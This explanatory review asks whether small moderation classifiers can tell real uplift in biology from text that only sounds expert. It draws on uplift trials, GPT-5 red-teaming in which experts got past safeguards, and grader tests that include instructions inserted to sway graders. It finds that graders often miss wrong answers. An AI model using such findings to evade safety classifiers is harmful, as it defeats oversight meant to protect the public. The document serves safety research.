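# Can small moderation models judge real uplift in expert-domain responses?

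## What uplift is and what a moderation model is asked to decide

Companies that offer large language models to the public also run automatic filters, called moderation models, guards or safety classifiers. These filters take the user's request, the large model's answer, or both, and label the text as allowed or not. Biology, chemistry and cybersecurity are of special concern because a capable enough model could help a malicious user make a weapon or break into a computer system. Doctors, vaccine researchers and network administrators use much of the same knowledge, so people in the field call it dual-use.

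The moderation model is usually much smaller than the model it screens, called the guarded model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an Anthropic announcement, describes the company's classifiers as "smaller, automated AI systems". According to the announcement, the guarded model, Fable 5, can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Whether a small classifier can tell real help in such a field from text that only sounds expert depends first on what counts as real help and on which question its developers trained it to answer.

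### Uplift

Uplift is the increase in what a person can actually do because of an AI's help, compared with what they could do without it. It is a difference between two conditions, so no text has uplift in itself. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define the harmful kind as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. Their baseline is a person with a search engine and ordinary documentation, and they express the comparison as a ratio:

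$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with AI}}{\text{performance of people without AI}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the AI added nothing, and a ratio of 5 means people did five times as well with it. If people score zero without AI and succeed with it, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning in itself.

Some organizations use the word differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute has in mind bad actors and real-world harmful tasks, and OpenAI, on the rare occasions it used the term, meant the change from one model version to the next. The baseline also varies. A small trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared Beam with another AI model, Kimi K3, so it measured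 what Beam adds for someone who already has Kimi K3. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls the notion "not well defined" and recommends measuring success at many points along a laboratory protocol instead of running a single yes-or-no test for uplift.

Human trials measure the difference directly. A moderation model has only the text, which can break a content policy while giving no uplift. The answer may be wrong, so that anyone who follows it fails. It may be so vague that the reader still has to find every important step. Or it may be accurate and detailed but appear in any textbook, so people without AI have it too. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) includes part of this in its definition of a harmful output, which must be unsafe, relevant to the request and useful. The paper reports that language models acting as judges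 tend to overrate the harmfulness of useless answers that merely agree to help, even when instructed to count them as harmless.

A cautious tone can also mislead, because the response may still contain what a malicious reader needs. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) gives this as the reason for scoring actionable detail separately from overall harmfulness.

### Four questions about one answer

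Someone who asks whether an answer is harmful may mean any of these:

- Topic: is it about a sensitive subject?
- Category: does it fall in a class of content that the policy forbids?
- Actionability: is it specific and complete enough for the reader to carry out?
- Correctness: would it work?

All four appear in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), in different places. A fast classifier checks whether content relates to biology (topic). If it does, a reasoning model determines which part of a taxonomy of biological threats the response belongs to, if any (category). OpenAI trained GPT-5 itself never to give detailed actionable assistance on dual-use topics (actionability). A separate language model lists the factual claims in an answer and checks them on the web (correctness). Humans who assessed the same claims agreed with it 75% of the time. But OpenAI built this grader to measure GPT-5's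 factual errors in ordinary use, and describes no correctness check in the biology filter.

The questions overlap. One of OpenAI's forbidden categories covers "any meaningfully uplifting assistance" with certain work on self-replicating biological agents, so the monitor has to judge uplift from the text to decide whether a response falls in the category. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how language models handle information-seeking, similarly fails an answer if reading it would bring someone with harmful aims "measurably closer" to achieving them. The grader estimates this without any measurement.

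A moderation model can also be confident that a response is unsafe when the response isn't actionable. In *BingoGuard*, Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) graded harmful responses by severity. For privacy invasion, the levels run from discussion through general and detailed instruction to actionable instruction. The probability that moderation models assigned to "unsafe" correlated only weakly with the severity level.

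A harmless invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a policy forbids instructions for baking cakes. A user asks how to make a sponge cake, and the guarded model gives exact weights, a mixing order and a tin size in a pastry chef's vocabulary. But the last line says to bake at 60 °C for 25 minutes, which would leave the batter liquid.

| Question | True answer for this recipe | If the classifier flags it | If the classifier lets it through |
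|---|---|---|---|
| Is it about baking? | Yes | Catch | Miss |
| Does it give instructions for a cake? | Yes | Catch | Miss |
| Can a reader follow it step by step? | Yes | Catch | Miss |
| Would it produce a cake? | No | False alarm | Correct pass |

A false alarm is harmless content that the classifier flags, and a miss is harmful content that it doesn't flag. Flagging this recipe is right under the first three questions and wrong under the correctness question. Even correctness is not quite the same as uplift. An experienced baker would spot the slip, set the oven to 180 °C and get some use from the rest, while a beginner who owns a cookbook would have done better without the AI. A flawless recipe copied from a flour packet gets a yes on all four questions but gives no uplift to anyone who has the packet.

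Developers have to define what counts as a classifier error, and Anthropic defines it by scope. A false positive occurs when the classifier flags out-of-scope content, and a false negative occurs when it misses in-scope content. Dual-use virology is in scope, so if a vaccine researcher asks about it and the system passes the request to a less capable model, the classifier has worked as intended, though anyone counting harmful uplift would call this a false positive.

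### How developers train a moderation model

*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes guardrail models as dedicated classifiers that check prompts and responses against a safety policy, before or after the guarded model writes its answer. The paper's own model has four tasks, none of which concerns correctness. It classifies content as safe or unsafe, distinguishes refusal from compliance, and identifies which of 14 kinds of harm and which of 11 kinds of attempt to get round the rules are present.

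Developers start from a written policy, gather or generate thousands of requests and answers, label each one, and adjust the model until its outputs match the labels. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a collection of more than 1.19 million examples. To keep the classifier from reacting to surface wording, the Qwen Team paired unsafe questions with safe ones of the same form, such as a question about bombs with "How to make a cake". Larger Qwen models voted on the label for each unlabelled example.

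In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) likewise used a jury of language models to label 60,361 records. In a comparison sample, the jury matched the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of responses. Neither account mentions anyone checking whether the instructions in an answer work. A classifier trained this way learns to reproduce judgements about policy. If the labellers overlook a technical error, the labels won't reflect it.

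Policies also differ enough to change a classifier's score. Before testing on ten public benchmarks, Ovalle and colleagues had two large language models compare each item's original label with the Iris policy. Both models rejected the label on about 16% of items, most of which the benchmarks had marked harmful. Letting those harmful-labeled items through would count as an error under the benchmark's policy but as correct under the Iris policy.

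Qwen3Guard illustrates the same point within a single model, because it has a third label, "controversial", for content whose status depends on context. It flagged 29.3% of the safe requests in Ovalle and colleagues' test set when they counted "controversial" as harmful, and 5.9% when they counted it as safe.

### Why the classifier is small, and where it sits

A guard runs on every message, so it adds cost and delay for every user, and nearly all users are harmless. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) sets a target of under 100 milliseconds for 90% of calls, which leaves no time for long reasoning. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guard that outputs only a label was about 150 times faster than one that writes out its reasoning first, and it was more accurate at judging responses. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that an early system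 added 23.7% to computing costs, while its successor added roughly 1%.

Developers measure a model's size in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The smallest text moderation models are encoders, which read the whole passage at once and output scores. Larger ones are language models adapted to output a verdict. Some of these use only a fraction of their parameters on each token (a word or piece of a word), and the number they use mostly determines how much computation they need to run.

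| Moderation model | Parameters | Form of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | Encoder; all labels in one pass |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | Short written label, or a score for each token |
| Shieldstral 1.0 | 3 billion | A single token |
| Iris Content Guard | 28.7 billion, 3.2 billion active per token | 14 scores, no written text |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 21 or 117 billion, 3.6 or 5.1 billion active | Written reasoning, then a verdict |

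Smaller still is the activation probe, which reads the guarded model's internal signals instead of its text.

Extra size seems to help most on hard cases. *GLiNER Guard* (2026), which presents another family of compact encoders, acknowledges that large guards keep an advantage on responses and on ambiguous cases that need longer reasoning. Many developers therefore save compute with a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier screens everything and a stronger one checks what it flags. *Exstill* (2026) identifies a drawback of this design, which is that the stronger classifier receives only the flagged traffic. Larger models are also not always more accurate. Iris Content Guard beat the 117-billion-parameter GPT-OSS-Safeguard by more than ten points on both requests and responses, although on a benchmark that its own developers built.

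A moderation model's position in the exchange matters as much as its size. An input classifier reads the user's request and can stop the exchange before the guarded model responds, but it has no answer to check for content or correctness. An output classifier reads the answer. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* defines harm differently for the two tasks. On the input side, it covers queries that raise potentially harmful topics or try to draw out an unsafe response, and on the output side, it covers content that delivers harmful information or advice.

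Moderating outputs poses a separate difficulty because chat systems show an answer while the guarded model is still writing it. A classifier that waits for the full answer acts after the user has read it, while one that scores each token has to judge an unfinished answer. In the sponge cake recipe, the fatal error comes in the last line, long after a token-by-token classifier would have cut the answer off.

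### Recall, precision and rare events

Once someone has fixed the question, counting is simple. Recall is the share of truly harmful items that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{catches}}{\text{catches} + \text{misses}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{catches}}{\text{catches} + \text{false alarms}}$$

F1 combines the two in one number, their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low:

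$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The false-alarm rate is something else again: the share of all harmless items that the classifier flags. It can be tiny while most flags are wrong, because precision also depends on how common harmful items are. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) and *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) both give the relation. With $p$ for the share of harmful items, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false-alarm rate,

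$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

A hypothetical service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 give real uplift. Its classifier has 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, the rate at which Anthropic's newer system refused harmless queries in a month of real traffic. The classifier catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags about 5,000 of the other 9,999,900. Its precision is therefore 90 out of 5,090, or under 2%, and its F1 is about 0.03. On a benchmark that is half harmful and half harmless, the same classifier would have a precision above 99.9% and an F1 of about 0.95.

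The effect appears in real tests even when harm is more common than that. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), only 6.5% of 945 responses were harmful, and one run had a precision of 0.689 while another, with fifteen more false alarms and one more miss, had 0.568. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) describes how operators of live systems often fix a small false-alarm rate and then measure recall. This can reveal differences between models with similar F1 scores. On requests, Ovalle and colleagues measured an F1 of 88.8% for Iris Content Guard and 88.5% for the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. When each could flag at most 5% of safe requests, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6%.

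The choice among the four questions directly affects these figures. Suppose 10,000 of the invented service's exchanges fall in a forbidden category, including the 100 that give real uplift, and the classifier catches 90% of both groups. It now raises about 14,000 flags. Its precision is 64% if the flags are scored by category, with 9,000 correct, but only 0.6% if they are scored by uplift, with 90 correct.

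## How human trials and expert graders measure real uplift

The calculation with 100 harmful exchanges assumed that those exchanges had already been identified. To identify them, researchers can give two groups of people the same task, let only one group use AI, and compare how well they do. They can also ask experts to grade the AI's written answers, or test the AI on questions for which experts have already written an answer key. A trial with people comes closest to measuring uplift but costs the most. An answer key is cheap to reuse, but a model's answers can match it without helping anyone carry out a task.

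### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, trying to teach themselves the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus doesn't cause disease. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial as the largest public one of its kind.

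All participants took a four-hour course in using AI before an independent statistician randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked. The other group of 77 had internet access plus the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

There were five tasks:

- measuring small volumes of liquid accurately with a pipette
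- cell culture, which here meant keeping human cells alive through three rounds of regrowth
- molecular cloning, or assembling two specified pieces of circular DNA
- getting cells to produce the virus
- measuring the amount of RNA in a sample

Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked.

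The researchers preregistered the trial, meaning they recorded their main measure before it began. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both groups together, so the assessors didn't know whether a sample's maker had used AI. However, the researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial ended, but before anyone had matched results to groups.

The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: cell culture, cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three, as did five of the 76 without it. The ratios below divide the AI group's success rate by the no-AI group's, as in the formula from Vaccaro and colleagues.

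| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The difference on the main measure was far from statistically significant, but other results suggested that AI might help. People with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and when Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead on 21 of them. However, the cell culture result was significant only among regular attenders, in a one-sided test with no correction for testing several tasks. The researchers also chose the pooled estimate in the last row after seeing how few people had finished.

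So few people finished that the trial had little statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect that exists. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It therefore can't establish that AI gave no help, but it does make a very large average effect unlikely for these people, tasks and models.

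Forecasters had expected much more uplift than the trial found. In a companion survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The predicted ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the internet group's was therefore 2.25, while the observed ratio was 0.79. Anyone who reads an answer and labels it "uplifting" is making the same kind of guess, usually with no trial to correct it.

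The amount of uplift also doesn't translate directly into risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the forecasters thought that a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial would go with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

One common explanation for the result is tacit knowledge, which people pick up at the bench and can't easily get from text. Two findings fit this explanation. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and people who used AI more did no better at cell culture.

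The chat records suggest another cause. The models gave participants good step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials in the cloning task. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group did, and those requests were correct about as often.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks to see how much of the failure came from bad plans. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested cloning materials, only 29 had a plan that could have worked, judging by their last attempt. Another 27 used a wrong combination of DNA pieces, and four used the wrong method. The original coding had made the failures look like problems of lab technique, because it counted 56 of the 60 as having requested the correct materials,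 and only 12 of those 56 made the correct DNA. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones.

Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 succeeded, or 41%, which Rodriguez and colleagues give as the highest plausible success rate for the hands-on part. These 29 may have been more able than the others, who might not have done as well even with good advice. The other 17 failed despite having a workable plan, so bench skill mattered too. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals rely too much on the idea of this barrier, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives them some support, since more than half of the novices without AI managed cell culture, which people traditionally learn from a mentor.

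Like the sponge cake recipe, the real cloning conversations are detailed, on topic and wrong. To catch the error, a moderation model would have had to examine the sequences closely enough to detect that the recommended pieces of DNA don't fit together.

The trial can't supply labels for training such a classifier either. At 23 prompts per person per day, the AI group typed about 65,000 prompts, while the trial recorded whether each person passed each task. Nobody can tell from a pass which of the hundreds of answers that person received helped them. Rodriguez and colleagues came closer to identifying this by tracing one decision through chats and notebooks, but they chose a step where the correct answer was known and easy to check.

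### Trials at a computer

Most human studies have tested planning and problem-solving on a screen. Hands-on studies before this one were rare, and usually short or very small. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, for instance, was a small pilot that compared AI plus internet with internet alone among people who had never worked in a biology laboratory.

The effect looks much larger for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of questions and computer tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten novices, from fields such as English and philosophy, alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, each did the long coding tasks either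 with AI or without it. Those with AI could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Experts with only the internet answered four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

A ratio can be large because its denominator is small. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, gives the accuracies as about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so most answers were wrong in both groups. Other weaknesses were that a few participants found questions from two of the public sets online and that everyone knew which condition they were in. One of the hardest tasks also gave both groups the key research paper, which probably made the measured benefit of AI smaller.

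Zhang and colleagues also found that nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so grading the models' text alone would overstate what these users gained from it.

Both trials used models from mid-2025, but their results differ by a factor of five. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, takes this difference as a sign that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. That explanation seems right but incomplete, because the two trials also differed in their participants and in how they scored success. The cloning task complicates the explanation too, because the novices went wrong at a step they could have done entirely on a computer.

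In a third design, which falls between these two, people write a plan with or without AI and experts grade it. In 2024, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* reported such a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse risky questions. With AI access, the experts' answers scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale and the students' answers scored 0.25 points higher, but neither gain was statistically significant. Earlier work had only shown that a model could produce sensitive information, without comparing it against existing resources.

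Developers have also run their own trials before releasing models. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply a stricter safety level to Claude Opus 4. But Zhang and colleagues also estimate that previous uplift studies had around eight to ten participants. In a group that small, one unusually able participant can shift the average substantially.

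### Three useful reports out of 46

Unlike trials, expert reviewers can judge one answer at a time. The clearest public example is the safety testing of GPT-5. OpenAI hired 19 people with PhDs in biological fields to get past the model's safeguards through its API, the interface software developers use. About half had tested OpenAI's models this way before, and OpenAI chose the others for their background in computational biology. They spent about 380 hours in total over ten days and shared what they learned in a common chat channel.

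They filed 46 reports of possible breaches, roughly one for every eight hours of work. Most contained some biological threat content that broke OpenAI's policy. OpenAI considered the information in only three to be specific, actionable and practically useful for developing a weapon, and says its output monitor would have blocked all three.

"Most" of 46 means at least 24. A classifier that flagged every report with forbidden content and no others would have 100% precision if scored by policy. If scored by usefulness, its precision would be between 7% and 13%, because only three of the flagged reports would concern an answer that could help anyone build something. Its recall would be 100% either way, so a developer who cares only about catching the dangerous cases would lose nothing, but the false positives would hurt researchers with legitimate questions.

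The three-in-46 figure shouldn't be applied to ordinary traffic. The reports came from specialists who were trying to break the system, and the model had already been trained to keep its answers on dual-use topics general, which would reduce the number of useful ones. OpenAI itself judged which answers were useful, and nobody tested the three in a laboratory. OpenAI also doesn't explain why it set aside the rest, which may have been vague, wrong, or available in any library. The reason matters a lot for a small classifier, because vagueness is visible in the text, but recognizing an error requires knowledge of the subject.

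A forbidden answer may be worth flagging even if it is useless to the user. The threat model in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card (2025) assumes that a malicious user would have to keep asking over weeks or months. On that view, even a harmless violation is evidence about the user, and OpenAI uses such evidence to find and ban accounts. This is a sound reason to detect violations, but detecting one doesn't show that the answer provided uplift.

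### How experts grade, and how far they agree

Some experts grade answers against a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should contain. Others score their overall impression or sort answers into a policy's categories. OpenAI used all three methods for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse and carry out tasks.

Seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours with a version of the agent that OpenAI had trained not to refuse. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. They thought it could compress days of research into minutes, especially for graduate students and for researchers from neighbouring fields who had laboratory experience. But they reported that it gave incorrect details, which could set a semi-experienced user back by months and cost thousands of dollars.

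An answer can score well overall and still fail in the laboratory, because the score averages over the answer's contents while a single bad step can make a procedure fail. A moderation model trained on overall scores would learn that such answers are very helpful. That is true for a reader who can spot the bad step, but the answer might leave a novice worse off than no answer would.

Published figures on how often two qualified people, reading the same answer separately, agree on whether it gives uplift are hard to find. OpenAI had biology experts label every example in the test set for its biology monitor and then "cross calibrated" the labels, but the system card doesn't report how often the experts disagreed beforehand. For its long-form questions on biological threats, OpenAI checked an automated grader against one trusted biosecurity expert and adjusted both the rubric and the grader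 in response. Because the check used only one expert, it couldn't show whether a second would have graded differently.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter procedure. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote 542 biology requests in three groups: those that models should refuse to almost everyone, those suitable only for verified researchers, and those that models should always answer. Each request had to pass three rounds of review and be accepted by consensus. This makes the labels dependable, but it excludes the requests on which reviewers couldn't agree, where a classifier most needs guidance. Marshall and colleagues describe the boundary of high risk as currently a gradient, with no solid line. The labels also apply to requests, so they don't show whether any particular answer would work.

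Some indirect evidence comes from tests on which experts try to match an answer key that other experts wrote. The best known in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, made by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It covers the practical problems that arise when a virology experiment goes wrong. In the format that Zhang and colleagues describe, each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and the respondent must mark all the true ones. Experts get 15 to 30 minutes per question and may look up anything but can't ask colleagues or an AI. According to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists on questions from their own specialties.

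The virologists often failed to match the answer key, and experts score low on several similar tests.

| Test | Who took it | Score against the key |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions, used by OpenAI | Human baseline | Average 40% |
| Finding the error in a laboratory procedure, 108 open questions, used by OpenAI | 19 scientists with PhDs | Median 42%, consensus 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice, used by OpenAI | PhD experts | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% |
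| ABC-Bench, three DNA design and laboratory automation tasks | 9 to 13 biologists per task | Means of 20%, 22% and 33% |

The second row is the most relevant to grading. OpenAI took common published procedures, put a serious error into each, described the failed result, and asked how to fix it. The median scientist, with a PhD and over a year of bench experience, got fewer than half right, even though they knew from the question that something was wrong. A reviewer grading a chatbot's fluent answer gets no such warning. Experts who label answers for correctness will therefore probably make a fair number of mistakes unless they can look things up, work within their own specialty and check one another.

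Rubrics also produce errors. In a separate campaign against GPT-5, OpenAI staff closely reviewed 60 reports that had counted as successes under ten bioweapons rubrics and judged two to be false positives of the rubrics.

Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for high scores on the Virology Capabilities Test and similar answer-key tests, but those models produced no measurable gain on the main laboratory task. This is partly because specialists write the test questions in technical language and include the relevant facts, whereas a novice has to work out what to ask and whether to believe the reply. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines the gap between what biosecurity evaluations measure and an estimate of actual risk. The Hewlett Foundation has given a University of Virginia team $3.4 million to study how well benchmark scores track laboratory ability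 (UVA School of Data Science, *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*).

### Why good labels are scarce

The most obvious reason is cost. For *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) wanted a human baseline for just three tasks. They looked for biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of practical molecular biology and two years of programming. Each could spend up to five hours on a task and earned $200 for finishing it. The researchers checked résumés and used screenshots to make sure nobody used AI. This took 175 hours of expert time and yielded 34 usable submissions.

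Moderation models need far more examples than that. Even at ten minutes per answer, an expert would need almost 200,000 hours, or about a hundred years of full-time work, to check the technical correctness of a collection as large as Qwen3Guard's 1.19 million examples. This helps explain why developers use juries of language models instead.

Few people are qualified to grade answers to the most sensitive questions. To test ChatGPT agent, SecureBio supplied two virologists with six and ten years of hands-on experience with highly dangerous human viruses. They tested the agent for about ten hours in total. Smaller specialties may have only a handful of suitable reviewers, most of whom have other jobs.

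A collection of dangerous questions with verified answers is itself dangerous, so its owners keep it private. SecureBio hasn't published two of the tests it used on ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI hasn't released its tacit-knowledge questions. Publishing a test also ruins it for later use, since models may train on the answers and human participants can look them up, as some did in Zhang and colleagues' study. But outside researchers can't check private labels or train open moderation models on them.

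Nobody can get the best label for the most dangerous answers, because that would mean following the instructions to see if they work. Hong and colleagues used a harmless virus as a stand-in and left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Marshall and colleagues call uplift studies "expensive, slow, and ethically constrained", and conclude that they can't replace tests of the models themselves.

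### How quickly the results date

Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial got access to GPT-5 only on day 28 of 39. The trial ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026, the same month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR wrote in its account of the trial's lessons that in-depth studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles.

An old result can mislead in either direction. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the 2025 models made several consequential mistakes in the cloning task that 2026 models no longer make, and that the older models handled badly written prompts much worse. They expect a new trial might find more uplift. The newer trial of the Beam model doesn't settle whether it would, because its control group had access to another AI model.

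Laboratory robots running AI-written code may also reduce the need for bench skills. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write the code for a robot to join pieces of DNA. A human assistant set up the equipment, told the model where everything was and passed back any error messages. All three attempts produced the correct DNA. This was a routine procedure with a commercial kit, so three successes are weak evidence about harder work, but a novice with such a robot would have needed less of the bench skill that Hong and colleagues' participants lacked.

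Labels go out of date, as trial results do. A reviewer in 2025 who marked an answer useless because a novice couldn't carry it out was judging the novice's tools as much as the text. The same answer may deserve a different label once the reader can ask a better model to correct it or have a machine do the pipetting.

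## Controlled tests of whether automated graders notice wrong answers

Researchers who can't get enough expert labels can change an answer in a known way and give both versions to an automated grader. Removing a step should lower the score for procedural detail, while changing only the layout should leave all scores unchanged. Nobody has to judge whether the original answer was good, because the edit determines which version should score higher. For the sponge cake, a tester would start with a sound recipe, change the oven temperature from 180 °C to 60 °C, and see whether the grader lowers the score.

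The simplest measure is directional accuracy, the share of edits after which the relevant score moves in the right direction. An unchanged score counts as an error, so a grader with a directional accuracy of 40% may have given both versions the same score most of the time rather than moved scores in the wrong direction.

### Three graders and ten scores

*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) reports six linked studies of safeguards for biology assistants, the last two of which tested graders. The graders were Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and o4-mini, all general-purpose language models. Mahato wanted to use them to check whether a safeguard that edits answers removes the risky content, but first tested each one against pass marks fixed in advance.

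Study 5 used 480 controlled edits and 120 natural comparisons between a draft and the answer a safeguard delivered. Half of the edits added or removed operational content of six types: the order of actions, exact settings, ways to optimize, troubleshooting, sourcing of materials, and readiness to begin. Another 120 made the answer less useful, 60 changed only the format, and 60 inserted instructions addressed to the grader. To avoid writing anything dangerous, Mahato built the operational edits from harmless templates, such as an instruction to set an unnamed setting to an unnamed value.

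In the main test, each grader read both versions and scored them on ten criteria at once. To qualify, it needed a directional accuracy of 90% overall and at least 80% on every criterion, and no more than 10% of its verdicts could reverse when the two versions swapped places. After 7,200 judgments, no grader had come close to qualifying.

| Grader | Ten scores at once, operational and usefulness edits | Ten scores at once, operational edits only | One question about one criterion, same operational edits |
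|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.4% | 46.5% | 93.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 13.1% | 79.0% |
| o4-mini | 40.6% | 21.3% | 88.5% |

(The first column of results leaves out malformed outputs, and the other two count them as errors.)

The last column comes from a side test in which Mahato asked the same models about the same pairs, but only whether one answer contained more, less or the same amount of a single named property. Accuracy rose by 47 to 67 percentage points. The models could evidently detect most of the edits, yet their ten-part scorecards rarely reflected them. In an earlier audit of 5,040 judgments, scores on operational edits moved the wrong way less than 2% of the time. Much more often, none of the six operational scores changed (51% of cases for Claude and 92% for Gemini).

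Study 6 tested additions and deletions separately, whereas the side test had combined them. It used 120 new answers and made two edited versions of each, one with an addition and one with a deletion. The same three graders judged all 240 edits under six prompts, with the answers shown in both orders, for a total of 8,640 judgments. The prompts asked about either all criteria or just one, and for either a numerical score or an ordinal one (more, less or the same). Two of the prompts also required the grader to quote the changed text.

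| What the prompt asks about | Numerical score | More, less or the same |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria at once | 53.3% | 57.6% |
| One criterion | 55.7% | 71.7% |
| One criterion, quoting the changed text | 40.9% | 42.5% |

With each source task weighted equally, Mahato estimates that asking about one criterion adds 8.3 points on average and ordinal scoring adds 10.8. Neither change does much alone, and most of the gain appears when they are combined. Even the best combination is still well below 90%.

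The poor results for quoting come mostly from formatting errors. On the ordinal version, Claude produced a usable output in only 3 of 480 attempts, and all three were right. o4-mini produced 427 usable outputs, of which 421 were right. A developer who wants an accurate grader might therefore gain more from rewriting the grader's question than from switching to a bigger model, provided that the model can follow the output format.

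### Placeholders and wrong answers

Mahato worked alone and used no human labels in either study, so the expected result for each edit depends on how the template was written. For example, a sentence that tells the reader to set an unnamed setting to an unnamed value contains no exact parameter, so a grader that leaves the score for exact parameters unchanged is arguably right. Gemini and o4-mini left it unchanged every time in the earlier audit. Mahato acknowledges that an unchanged score can reflect a reasonable reading of the rubric. But this can't explain the whole failure, because the same models usually gave the expected answer when asked about a single property.

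The operational edits also test only whether an answer contains instructions, so a grader could score 100% on them and still pass false instructions, such as a recipe that sets the oven to 60 °C. The earlier audit did include a small number of edits that made answers wrong, 30 for each type below. Of these types, only the wrong-answer swaps leave the answer looking normal.

| Edit | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | o4-mini |
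|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the answer with a generic non-answer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Remove the direct answer | 100% | 90.0% | 96.4% |
| Append a contradictory choice | 81.7% | 96.7% | 38.3% |
| Substitute a wrong answer | 48.3% | 38.3% | 89.7% |

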